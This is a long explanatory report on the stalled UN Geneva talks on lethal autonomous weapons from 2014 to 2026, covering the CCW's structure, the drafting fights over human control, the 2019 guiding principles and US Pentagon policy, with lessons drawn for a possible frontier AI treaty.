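# The stalled UN talks on autonomous weapons and their lessons for a frontier AI treaty

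## What are the Geneva talks, and why compare them with a frontier AI treaty?

Autonomous weapons and frontier AI are both fast-moving technologies. A few states lead in them, and many others want international rules. An autonomous weapon, once activated by a person, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the systems that developers build on them. Since 2014, states have met in Geneva to discuss rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. A treaty on frontier AI is still a proposal.

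The reason to compare the Geneva talks with a frontier AI treaty is political. By August 2026, 130 countries had declared support for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons, according to *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a paper by Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups. The United States and Russia, both leading developers of such weapons, opposed binding rules, and under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons one objection can block a decision. In November 2026 the states agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 and left open whether it would be legally binding. An Associated Press report, published by WFTV as *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, described this as the latest failure to set guardrails for AI.

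Anyone seeking a frontier AI treaty can expect a similar line-up of countries, since most leading models come from companies in the United States and China. The comparison has limits, because armies buy autonomous weapons for one purpose, while private companies build frontier models and sell them for almost any use.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The Israeli-made Harpy, an armed drone, is an autonomous weapon. Its operators launch it over an area where they expect enemy air defences. The drone circles until it detects radar signals that match a stored list, then picks one source and dives on it. The operators choose the area and the kind of target, but they do not choose the particular radar or the moment of attack, and nobody approves the strike. The American MQ-9 Reaper, as normally flown, is not an autonomous weapon, because a crew on the ground watches the video feed, chooses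 the target and fires.

The Harpy also shows that an autonomous weapon need not use AI in the modern sense, because matching a signal against a list is an old technique. The Turkish news channel Anews also says that some autonomous weapons don't use AI, and adds that AI may make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict or explain. The weapons debate is closest to the debate about frontier models on this problem of predicting and explaining behaviour.

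UN documents use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. The Group of Governmental Experts, or GGE, has worked on them since 2017 and is open to all states that have joined the CCW. The December 2025 version of its chair's running draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes such a weapon as a combination of arms and technical parts that can find, choose and attack a target "without intervention by a human operator". The description still applies if a person set the target parameters beforehand, or if the user aims the weapon at objects and kills nobody.

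The group revised the wording in September 2026, and the chair stated for the record how to read it. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, a system is judged by what it can do, whatever its designers intended. On that reading, a drone that can hunt on its own would seem to count even if it also has a manual mode. The chair also distinguished between soldiers picking out a particular enemy formation themselves and soldiers giving the machine a class of targets and leaving it to choose within that class. A weapon used in the second way, as a Harpy is, still fits the description. This is still a working characterisation, which states may change.

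### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, covers every weapon, autonomous ones included. Three of its rules govern any attack:

- Distinction: attackers must tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military ones, and may aim only at the military side.
- Proportionality: they must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.
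- Precaution: they must take feasible steps to spare civilians, for instance by verifying a target or calling off a strike.

The radar-hunting drone may identify a radar correctly, which goes some way towards distinction, but the radar may be next to an occupied block of flats. Someone has to weigh the danger to the residents against the military value of destroying the radar. If no person sees the target before the strike, the commander must make that judgement before launch, based on a forecast of what the drone will meet. The forecast becomes less reliable as the area and flight time increase. The December 2025 draft therefore has states limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a system can carry out on its own.

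Two older rules concern the weapon itself. States may not use weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, or weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. ICRC's *1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2023), a factsheet from the International Committee of the Red Cross, presents the CCW as the application of these two customary rules to particular weapons. (Customary law consists of rules that bind states because states follow them as law, with or without a treaty.)

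Governments agree that this body of law applies to autonomous weapons but disagree about whether it is enough. Russia told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions and that each state should decide for itself how to exercise human control, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria warned the same meeting against a multitude of national interpretations. The International Committee of the Red Cross sides with Austria. Its paper *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* calls for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, with limits on the rest. Diplomats call this the two-tier approach.

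Russia's position has some merit, since a commander who sends out a weapon that cannot tell a bus from a tank already breaks the law. But what counts as "excessive" or "feasible" is a matter of judgement. If each army decides for itself how much human judgement an attack requires, the answers will differ, and outsiders will have no agreed standard for faulting any of them.

### How the CCW is built

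The CCW is a framework convention. The main treaty holds general provisions, such as how states join and how they can add to it, and the prohibitions are in separate protocols. Each of the five protocols is annexed to the convention and legally binds only the states that consent to it. The last column gives the number of states that had accepted each protocol by March 2025, according to *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, a list maintained by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). The convention itself then had 128 states parties.

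| Protocol | Adopted | Subject | States bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1980 | Ban on weapons that injure mainly by fragments invisible to X-rays | 121 |
| II, as amended | 1980, amended 1996 | Limits on mines, booby traps and similar devices | 107 |
| III | 1980 | Limits on incendiary weapons | 117 |
| IV | 1995 | Ban on lasers designed to blind permanently | 111 |
| V | 2003 | Duties to clear unexploded and abandoned munitions | 99 |

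The numbers differ because each state chooses which protocols to accept. Article 4 of the CCW, in full the *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980), requires a state that joins to accept at least two protocols and allows it to decline the others. A protocol enters into force six months after the twentieth state consents. A state can leave on a year's notice, but if it is at war when the year ends, it remains bound until the fighting ends.

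Campaigners cite Protocol IV as a precedent because states banned blinding lasers before armies had taken them into general use. Protocol III is a less encouraging precedent. It covers weapons "primarily designed" to start fires or burn people, and states have argued for decades over munitions that burn people but have another main purpose, as the lawyer Natalie Nunn recounts in the Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026). The expert group seems to have avoided this problem by describing autonomous weapons in terms of what they can do.

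A new protocol usually begins with a mandate, the agreed wording that sets out what a body may produce and by when, and diplomats fight over its verbs. In 2013 the states parties asked for informal meetings "to discuss" questions about autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Ten years later they told the expert group to agree by consensus on "a set of elements of an instrument", and left open whether that instrument would be legally binding. That was still a discussion mandate, because the group could finish its work without anyone having promised a treaty. A negotiating mandate would direct states to write a protocol. In November 2026 delegates settled on "elaborate", which falls somewhere between the two, after some of them refused "negotiate", as the conference president explained in Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop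 international 'killer robots' pact*.

The expert group drafts and recommends, but the states parties decide whether to open negotiations, chiefly at the Review Conference they hold every five years. Both bodies work by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no state objects. Once the states parties adopt a protocol, each government decides whether to be bound by it. The process can be fairly short. For Protocol V, government experts worked for two years before the states parties adopted the text in November 2003, according to the foreword of the ICRC's *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2005), and the protocol entered into force three years later.

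The convention also provides a less-used way to start negotiations. Under Article 8, any state party can propose a protocol in writing, and if a majority of the parties, currently 65, agree, the UN Secretary-General convenes a negotiating conference open to all states. Stop Killer Robots recommended this route in case consensus failed, but a majority may not be able to adopt a protocol this way. The article, as reproduced in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1984), has the conference adopt new protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", and Arms Control Association's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) At a Glance* takes the rule to be that all states parties must agree.

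A reluctant state can thus block a protocol, or let it pass and decline to join. It may choose to block because governments worry that agreed language will gradually come to bind them even if they don't join. Türkiye appeared to show this concern in September 2026, when it joined the consensus on the expert group's text but put on record that it did not accept the wording as settled customary law, which would apply to states whatever treaties they had joined.

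The CCW's main attraction is its membership. The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Ukraine are all parties, though Iran and North Korea are not. In the 1980 preamble, the drafters hoped that all states would join, "especially the militarily significant States", and this has largely happened.

### Treaties, declarations, resolutions and pledges

Such talks could produce a protocol, and proposals for frontier AI include several other possible results. The proposals differ most in whom they would bind.

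Unlike a treaty, which binds the states that consent to it, a political declaration creates no legal obligation. Critics can remind the governments that endorsed it of their promise, but no court will enforce it. The expert group has had such a declaration among its options since 2018.

A UN General Assembly resolution is addressed to all member states, including those that voted against it, but on matters such as weapons it is only a recommendation. In October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), 163 states backed it. The resolution did not legally require the United States or Russia to negotiate.

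A company pledge, such as a developer's promise to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, commits only the company that makes it, and the company can usually withdraw it. Declarations, nonbinding resolutions and company pledges are together called soft law, meaning principles and promises that states or companies accept without legal obligation.

Pledges have played little part in Geneva, where governments both make the rules and command the armies that would follow them. They matter more for frontier AI because companies hold the technology. A treaty would apply to those companies only through their governments, which would have to pass laws, issue licences or carry out inspections. The CCW's amended Protocol II works this way on a small scale, requiring each state to take legal and other steps to prevent violations by people on its territory.

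### Three choices

Anyone who wants an international agreement on frontier AI has to decide where to negotiate it, what to do about states that refuse, and whether to begin with voluntary or binding rules. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons offer evidence on all three decisions.

The CCW includes the leading military powers and gives each of them a veto. The General Assembly decides by majority, but its recommendations are not binding. Willing states can also negotiate a treaty outside both, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 after the CCW failed to agree on a ban.

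That last course raises the problem of holdouts, which are states that block an agreement or stay outside it, especially states that have the technology in question. A ban accepted only by states without advanced drones would change little on the battlefield at first, though it might shape what other states consider acceptable. Waiting for the holdouts also has a drawback, because it lets the states with the most to lose from a rule decide when it is adopted. The problem may be worse for frontier AI, since a treaty without the United States or China would leave out most of the companies it was meant to govern.

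The choice between soft and binding rules depends partly on the other two. States that will not accept a treaty may accept a declaration, which may make later law easier to agree on by settling terms and habits. Governments may also cite the declaration while they put off binding law. Since 2014 the Geneva talks have produced much agreed language but no protocol, which is consistent with either possibility.

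## What did the talks produce between 2014 and September 2026?

By September 2026 the Geneva talks had produced one substantial document, a non-binding set of "elements" for a possible agreement on autonomous weapons. States had been talking for twelve years and wrote most of the text in the last three.

### Informal meetings and the first expert group, 2014–2019

The meetings of 2014, 2015 and 2016 were informal. Each produced a report for the annual meeting of CCW states parties, according to Digital Watch. Because the mandate was only to discuss, a meeting could succeed without agreement on a rule. At the Fifth Review Conference in 2016, the states parties set up the expert group to build on this work.

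Because the expert group could make recommendations, its talks exposed the main disagreement. In the last week of August 2018, it discussed whether to start formal negotiations that might lead to a ban. The United States and Russia were among a few countries that blocked the move, according to POLITICO's *US, Russia block formal talks on whether to ban "killer robots"* (2018). The session ended with non-binding recommendations that avoided the question. A year later, the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, which were also non-binding.

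### Deadlock, 2021–2023

The Sixth Review Conference, held from 13 to 17 December 2021, could have opened negotiations on a protocol, but the states parties failed to agree on a mandate and kept the expert group going instead. The United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) records that the group met for one week in March 2022 and another in July.

Disputes over procedure hindered the talks that year. At CCW meetings, some states have refused to confirm the rules of procedure, blocked observers from taking part or insisted on meeting informally, according to Laura Varella, who follows the talks for Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (*CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, 2025). Since procedural decisions also need consensus, a single delegation can hold up a meeting before discussion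 of weapons begins.

The group's conclusions in this period had little substance. In May 2023 it agreed in a report that states must comply with their obligations under international law throughout a weapon's life cycle, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023). No government had disputed this, and the group had made little progress on whether existing law was enough.

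### The 2023 mandate

In November 2023 the states parties gave the group a more demanding task, to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The United Nations' *Final report* (2025), from a later annual meeting, reproduces the full mandate. Elements are draft provisions that negotiators could later put into an agreement. Because the mandate left the nature of the instrument open, Austria and Brazil could work towards a protocol and the United States and Russia towards guidelines, all on the same draft.

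The group was to meet for ten days a year and report to the Seventh Review Conference in 2026. The states parties asked it to finish preferably before the end of 2025, but it needed the extra year.

The compromise made drafting possible, but the question of legal force came up again whenever delegates had to choose between "states shall", which is treaty language, and "states should", which is advice. Delegations that opposed a treaty had reason to resist "shall", and those that believed a duty already existed had reason to resist "should".

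### The rolling text

The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put forward a single draft during the second session of 2024. He assembled it from states' proposals and revised it as the talks went on, so delegates called it the rolling text. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists a version from 26 November 2024 and full or partial revisions in March, May and September 2025.

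The draft had five sections, which delegates called boxes. Box I described the weapons, Box II restated existing law, Box III contained the prohibitions and the rules on human control, Box IV covered legal review and testing, and Box V covered responsibility. Much of the argument in September 2025 concerned Box I. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* (Varella, 2025) reports that delegations discussed a revised version one day and new wording from the Red Cross on a weapon's "critical functions" the next. These are the steps by which a weapon finds, chooses and attacks a target.

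In den Bosch made three changes of substance in the version of 18 December 2025, which he explained to observers the following month. The observers included campaign groups and states outside the convention. Ray Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, summarises the meeting:

- He removed a passage that defined "lethal".
- He restored the word "identify", so that a weapon had to identify, select and engage a target to meet the description. Some observers feared a loophole here. If a person had already told the weapon what to look for, its owner might argue that the weapon had identified nothing. In den Bosch added a clause to close the gap, but a few observers doubted that it would.
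- He moved human judgement and control from Box II, on existing law, to Box III, on duties specific to autonomous weapons.

That last move touched on a disagreement that continued into 2026. At the March session, some delegations opposed the concept of human control because it is not in the existing law of armed conflict. Pakistan replied that the test should be whether the safeguards could meet the challenges of this century, according to Varella (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. Pakistan had the stronger argument, at least under the mandate, because states had asked for elements of a new instrument, and an instrument limited to words already in the law would add nothing to it.

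### A 31-minute annual meeting

The convention itself was functioning poorly by then. The states parties had planned a three-day annual meeting for November 2025, but it lasted 31 minutes, by Varella's count, and consisted of administrative decisions.

The immediate cause was that nobody wanted to chair the meeting. CCW chairs come from groups of states. In September 2025, the Non-Aligned Movement (a bloc of mostly developing countries), the Western group and the Eastern European group told the secretariat that they had no candidate. In October the Non-Aligned Movement put forward a Ugandan diplomat, Arthur Sewankambo Kafeero. According to the United Nations report, his nomination was conditional on the meeting lasting one day and having no general debate.

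The Review Conference also had trouble finding a president. The Eastern European group gave up its right to name one, and the states parties passed the task to the Non-Aligned Movement. A Swiss ambassador eventually took the post, although Switzerland does not belong to that movement. Varella found the reluctance unsurprising after years of procedural obstruction. The 2025 meeting did at least schedule the expert group's final two sessions, without which the group could not have finished its text.

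### More support, and a harder American line

In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. The number was still just over 40 when the March 2026 session opened, but Varella reports that it had passed 70 by the end of the week, after a group of African states joined the call. In August Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW states parties among the supporters. By the end of the final session the total was 76, including 70 states parties, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026).

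Seventy states parties are a majority, enough to request a negotiating conference under Article 8. But the expert group works by consensus, so supporters could not adopt anything there by majority.

The United States moved in the other direction in March, when its delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". Many delegations objected that this was too weak to protect civilians. Varella links the American position to a domestic dispute in which the government had penalised the AI company Anthropic for refusing to allow its Claude model in fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. The timing fits, but a dispute with one supplier does not prove what instructions the delegation had.

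A senior diplomat told Reuters in September that the American position had hardened over the previous six months. The United States wanted something closer to guidelines, and Russia, India and Türkiye supported that approach. Two diplomats said the United States had formally asked at least six countries to support its view of the draft. One of the diplomats took this as a sign that it was trying to reach an agreement.

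### The last week

Delegates began the final session on 31 August 2026 with a draft report that In den Bosch had circulated in July. He issued a revision on the morning of Thursday, 3 September, with a day and a half of the session left.

The revision dropped a paragraph from the December draft saying that states "shall refrain from" making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. According to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), In den Bosch said he had removed it because some delegations would not accept "shall", which implied a treaty, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already had. He concluded that the paragraph would have to wait for future negotiations.

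Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion, but not every advocate of strict rules would have wanted to keep the paragraph. It let states keep some prohibited weapons for training and for developing countermeasures, and this exception worried some participants in Acheson's January meeting. One participant wanted the whole paragraph removed because it borrowed language from the treaty banning cluster munitions but left out that treaty's reporting and transparency duties.

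Several delegations, including Canada and South Korea, were ready to accept the revised draft as it stood. Switzerland called it the minimum basis for moving forward and warned that further deletions could jeopardize the whole package. The United States praised the overall approach but wanted to check that every statement of law was accurate, which it described as a technical exercise. Russia asked for more "fine-tuning". In den Bosch then moved discussion of the paragraphs on human control to an informal meeting that evening.

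By Friday, diplomats were telling Le Poidevin that American and Russian changes might prevent any agreement. That afternoon the chair, In den Bosch, read his interpretation of the weapon description into the record. According to the United Nations transcript, he then suspended the meeting until half past seven and proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic device that keeps a meeting officially on its last day after midnight. This is why he dates the adoption to 4 September, while Human Rights Watch says the talks ended in the early hours of 5 September.

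### What happened to the wording

The table compares the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS with the adopted report. Except for the entry on targets, the right-hand column is based on UN transcripts of what the chair and delegations said in the final session and at a preparatory meeting the following week.

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to comply with international law, in particular humanitarian law | "Control and human judgment" are needed to comply with the international law that applies in armed conflict |
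| Checking of targets | States should ensure that a human assesses legal obligations, in particular the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets | No requirement for humans to review targets that AI has selected, by the *Washington Post*'s account |
| "Lethal" | A weapon can count even if it only injures people or damages objects | A weapon with the described capability counts, whatever its designers intended, on the chair's reading |
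| Unpredictable effects | No use of a weapon if its effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires | No such prohibition, according to Brazil |

The word order in the first row may matter. In the earlier phrase, "human" can describe both judgement and control, but in the later one it describes only judgement. That would have made the later phrase easier for the United States to accept, since it had rejected "human control" in March. Italy added that people may exercise this judgement and control "directly or indirectly", which leaves room for a commander who sets limits before launch and sees no target afterwards.

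The word "lethal" stayed in the name of the weapons, and diplomats were still arguing over "lethality" on the final day. The group considered but did not adopt proposals to define the weapons by their purpose or primary function. But the final description contains a sentence, absent from the December draft, that seems to exclude a weapon sent against a "specific group of targets", such as a formation that soldiers have picked out themselves. The scope of this exclusion will depend largely on how precisely soldiers must pick out the group. The chair's explanation helps, and Ireland and Colombia both gave it weight, but it is a statement in the record and not part of the description.

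### The Washington Post's account

On 26 September the *Washington Post* reported that the United States and Russia had forced the removal of key safeguards, including a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. The Indian news agency IANS summarised the story in *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026).

The other evidence largely supports the *Post*'s account of who weakened the text. Human Rights Watch names the same two governments and says they insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. Reuters reported their late proposals during the talks. At the preparatory meeting, Austria complained of important deletions and of "partly fundamental changes" that a few delegations had brought at the last minute, but it did not name the delegations. The public record does not show which delegation asked for which cut, because the decisive bargaining took place in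 informal sessions.

Some provisions clearly disappeared very late. On Thursday the draft still covered "material" changes to a weapon's mission, and on Friday afternoon Türkiye was still entering a reservation about mission parameters. Norway and France later listed human control over such changes among the missing items. In a Reuters report published by Asharq Al-Awsat as *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva* (2026), Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, said that states' work had been "substantially diluted in the last hours".

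The December draft did not require a person to approve each target. Such a rule would have amounted to a ban, since these weapons by definition select and attack targets without a human operator stepping in. The closest provision was the one in the table, under which a human should assess the legal position, and a commander could do that before launch for a whole area and a whole class of targets. During the last session Human Rights Watch (2026) was still urging states to keep a similar provision, with oversight by a "responsible chain of command" so that a human could assess whether an attack was legal. If the *Post* meant this safeguard, its removal was a real loss, but a smaller one than the phrase "review targets" suggests.

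The text had not steadily strengthened before September, either. Brazil told the preparatory meeting that all earlier versions had referred to reliability and predictability. The December 2025 draft contains neither word, and observers complained about the omission in January. Ireland found both in the version of 5 June 2026, and Armenia welcomed the safeguards on reliability as late as 3 September. The chair had evidently restored the language, and the group removed it again in the final bargaining. Before the last day, the chair had already decided on his own to remove the paragraph on making and acquiring unlawful weapons, after objections from delegations he did not name.

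### What was gained and what was lost

The clearest gain is the description of the weapons. The American delegation said that agreement on a description had "long eluded us", and negotiators cannot write a rule until they know what it covers. In August the ICRC (2026) called the July version a workable foundation for everything after it and asked states not to narrow it. The version they adopted may be somewhat narrower, but it still describes the weapons by what they can do.

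States also agreed that lawful use of these weapons requires control and human judgment, and that nobody can transfer responsibility for their use to a machine. Russia, the United States and Türkiye all joined that consensus, but Türkiye put on record that the references to control and judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control. A government that reads the text this way can accept it without changing how its army operates.

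Delegations disagreed about whether the two-tier approach had survived. Spain and France said that it had, because the report contains both prohibitions and regulations. Cuba listed it among the losses. The report does have both tiers, but the remaining prohibitions seem mostly to repeat bans that already apply to every weapon. The Red Cross wanted to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, but the report includes neither ban. The Red Cross told the preparatory meeting that the group had recalled general rules without turning them into specific guidance for those who develop and use the weapons.

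Human Rights Watch says the text also lost its references to design and development, ethical considerations, and predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The last four affect how well a commander can predict what a weapon will do before launch and how well investigators can explain a strike that goes wrong. They would have mattered most for weapons that use modern AI. The chair pointed to a remaining requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and likely effects. This partly addresses the same concerns, but it sets no standard for reliability and doesn't specify what records the weapon must keep.

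On balance, the group gave negotiators a usable starting point but put few new limits on armies. Human Rights Watch, the Red Cross and Norway all judged the text sufficient to begin negotiations, and Norway argued that states could settle the missing provisions as they negotiated. Türkiye, which had accepted the same text, said it should not become the basis for a legally binding instrument. The report left that choice to the Review Conference in November, which would also decide by consensus.

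## What did the 2019 guiding principles change?

The eleven guiding principles of 2019 gave diplomats a shared vocabulary for autonomous weapons, and some of it is still used in the September 2026 report. There is little sign that the principles changed what any army buys or does. They are the closest the Geneva talks have come to testing voluntary rules, because governments had several years to act on them before anyone drafted more demanding ones.

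### The eleven principles

The states parties endorsed the principles at their annual meeting in November 2019. According to the United Nations report of that meeting, states affirmed them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so a government could accept all eleven without taking a position on a treaty. The opening paragraph of the principles said that international law and "relevant ethical perspectives" should guide the group's further work.

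| Subject | Principles | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Existing law | (a), (h) | Humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons. States should consider how the technology could help them comply with the law. |
| Human responsibility | (b), (c), (d) | People remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. The interaction between people and machines should keep the use of a weapon lawful. States must ensure accountability, including through a "responsible chain of human command and control". |
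| Weapons review | (e) | States developing or acquiring a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. |
| Risk | (f), (g) | States should consider hacking, physical security, proliferation and the danger that terrorists obtain the weapons. Risk assessment should be part of design, testing and deployment. |
| Machines as people | (i) | Policy measures should not treat the technology as human. |
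| Civilian uses | (j) | Talks and policies should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology. |
| Forum | (k) | The CCW is an appropriate framework for the issue. |

None of the eleven guiding principles bans a weapon or requires a person to approve an attack. The principle against treating machines as human supports the one on responsibility, because people who launch a drone can more easily blame it if a rule describes it as "deciding" to kill.

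### How ten became eleven

The expert group started from points it had already settled. At its first meeting, in 2017, it concluded that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that states are responsible for the weapons they deploy, according to Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting*.

Ten of the principles date from the last week of August 2018, when the United States and Russia helped to block a move towards negotiations. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists drafts of the conclusions from 29, 30 and 31 August and a further version from 1 September. The UN Secretary-General's office welcomed the consensus in a press release on 3 September.

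The ten said nothing specific about how people and machines should work together. Delegates had discussed the subject at length, as GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) shows. They considered six stages at which people influence what a weapon does:

- political direction before development
- research and development
- testing and certification
- deployment, training and command
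- use, including calling off an attack
- assessment afterwards

The states did not agree on how much human involvement each stage of a weapon's life cycle needed, and recorded only that it would be useful to keep discussing the "extent and quality" of that involvement.

The eleventh principle, added in 2019 and listed as (c) in the final version, covers human–machine interaction. Under this principle, the interaction may take various forms at various stages, but it should ensure that a weapon's potential use is lawful. States should consider the setting and the weapon's characteristics and capabilities when determining how much interaction is needed and of what quality. An army planning to launch a radar-hunting drone would thus have to treat an empty stretch of coast differently from a city, but the principle does not specify how closely the army should supervise the drone in either place.

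The Red Cross welcomed the addition in ICRC (2019), its statement to the November meeting. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons policy, was less enthusiastic, pointing out that this paragraph was the 2019 version's only addition to the 2018 list (Article 36 (2019)).

### What the principles add to existing law

The principles add little that is mandatory. The word "must" appears in only three of them, on human responsibility, accountability and weapons review. Those on accountability and weapons review refer expressly to obligations states already have under international law.

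The review principle closely follows Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, notes in its yearbook that the protocol already requires such reviews. The United States has not ratified the protocol, and because the principle applies "in accordance with States' obligations", it does not clearly give the United States a new duty.

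The principle on human responsibility goes slightly further by stating that accountability cannot pass to a machine, which older treaties had no reason to say. This follows from existing law, which addresses states and people, but having it in writing is useful before a government argues the opposite in court.

The principles on risk go beyond the law of armed conflict, but they are phrased as recommendations ("should"). A state can follow the one on hacking by considering the danger and deciding to accept it. The principles on describing weapons in human terms, civilian uses and the choice of forum are instructions to negotiators and do not apply to armies.

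The group deliberately relied on a familiar framework, international humanitarian law (IHL). The chair's summary of the 2019 session, GGE on LAWS (2019), describes the work as "rooted in IHL language and concepts" throughout. This made agreement easier but excluded most of what was new.

States could have agreed on more without a treaty. One 2018 proposal called for a political declaration that would affirm that human control over the use of force is necessary and include elements of transparency and technology review. The 2019 principles include a review of weapons, but they contain no general requirement of human control and do not address transparency between states.

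### The commentaries of 2020

Delegates at the 2019 session were already considering how to "operationalise" the principles, according to Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS*. The 2020 chair, Latvian ambassador Jānis Kārkliņš, asked governments for written commentaries. Austria, Australia, China, Cuba, France and Germany were among those that replied, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. In September 2020, the chair published a paper on what the commentaries had in common.

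Article 36's *Autonomous weapons* describes the exercise as asking states to explain what they took the principles to mean. A government could therefore discuss human responsibility at length without saying whether it had acted on the principles, for example by changing a training manual. Some states may have described their own practice, but the exercise set no common questions about implementation, so the commentaries are a poor basis for judging compliance.

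At the same meeting in November 2019, the states parties repeated their call for every party to report on its compliance with the convention and its protocols. They did not ask for reports on the principles, or set a deadline or review for them. They did allow the expert group to "further develop and elaborate" the principles. The group returned to them over three sessions in 2021 but could not reach consensus on any conclusions, Digital Watch reports.

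### Directive 3000.09

There is no known, well-documented case of a state changing a weapon, a doctrine or a procurement rule because of the principles. The United States is a good place to look for one because its main policy on the subject, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 (*Autonomy in Weapon Systems*), is public and the Pentagon revised it after 2019.

Much of the resemblance between the directive and the principles cannot be due to the Geneva talks, because the directive is older. Ash Carter, then deputy defense secretary, signed the first version in November 2012, years before the expert group first met. It aimed to reduce failures that could lead to an "unintended engagement", which the Federation of American Scientists explains as damage to people or objects that the operators did not mean to target. It also required designers to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate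 levels of human judgment over the use of force. The directive may have influenced the principles, since American diplomats took part in drafting them.

The revision of January 2023 is a better test. According to the trade publication Breaking Defense, it expanded the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added ethical principles, a flowchart for officials and a working group, but no major new limits on development. In the department's own account, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, Garamone (2023) says the directive's core had not changed. He attributes the update to advances in technology, changes in the department's structure and a changed security environment. The Geneva principles are not among his reasons. Officials may have had them in mind anyway, but the known facts can be explained without them.

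By 2026 the American government wanted a looser directive. On 5 June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In his letter to the defense secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or left commanders and operators less able to exercise judgment. The deadline passed on 3 September, during the final week of the expert group's talks. No revised directive had become public by early December, so the 2023 version is still the latest published text.

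The principle on weapons review does little to constrain a government that wants to move quickly, as a related order shows. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to complete legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Not all of these weapons are autonomous, but for those that are, a ten-day review could satisfy the principle, which doesn't specify how thorough a review must be.

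The Pentagon also has its own non-binding rules, six tenets for responsible AI set out in a 2021 memo. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten military AI projects. Most of the projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). But four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment.

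Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Even so, Congress has some idea of how far officials follow the tenets. The Geneva principles have no auditor, so governments' claims about them are hard to check.

### Traces in later texts

Some diplomatic documents did endorse or reuse the principles. A declaration by the Alliance for Multilateralism, a grouping promoted by France and Germany, encouraged states to promote the principles' application worldwide. The expert group's mandate for 2022 (reproduced in GGE on LAWS, 2022) repeated the principles' opening sentence on international law and ethical perspectives almost word for word.

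In 2026 the chair, Robert in den Bosch, considered annexing the new elements to the group's report, as states had done with the 2019 principles, according to a United Nations transcript. The report that states adopted that September also kept the idea from the 2019 list that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. Delegates may not have taken it from there, since the idea follows from existing law.

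Other parts of the 2019 consensus did not hold. The United States and Russia agreed in 2019 that ethical perspectives should guide the group's work. In September 2026, their delegations secured the removal of a provision on ethical aspects, according to the *Washington Post*, as relayed by UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*. This did not strictly contradict their earlier position, because agreeing that ethics should guide a discussion is a weaker commitment than agreeing that it should limit the use of a weapon.

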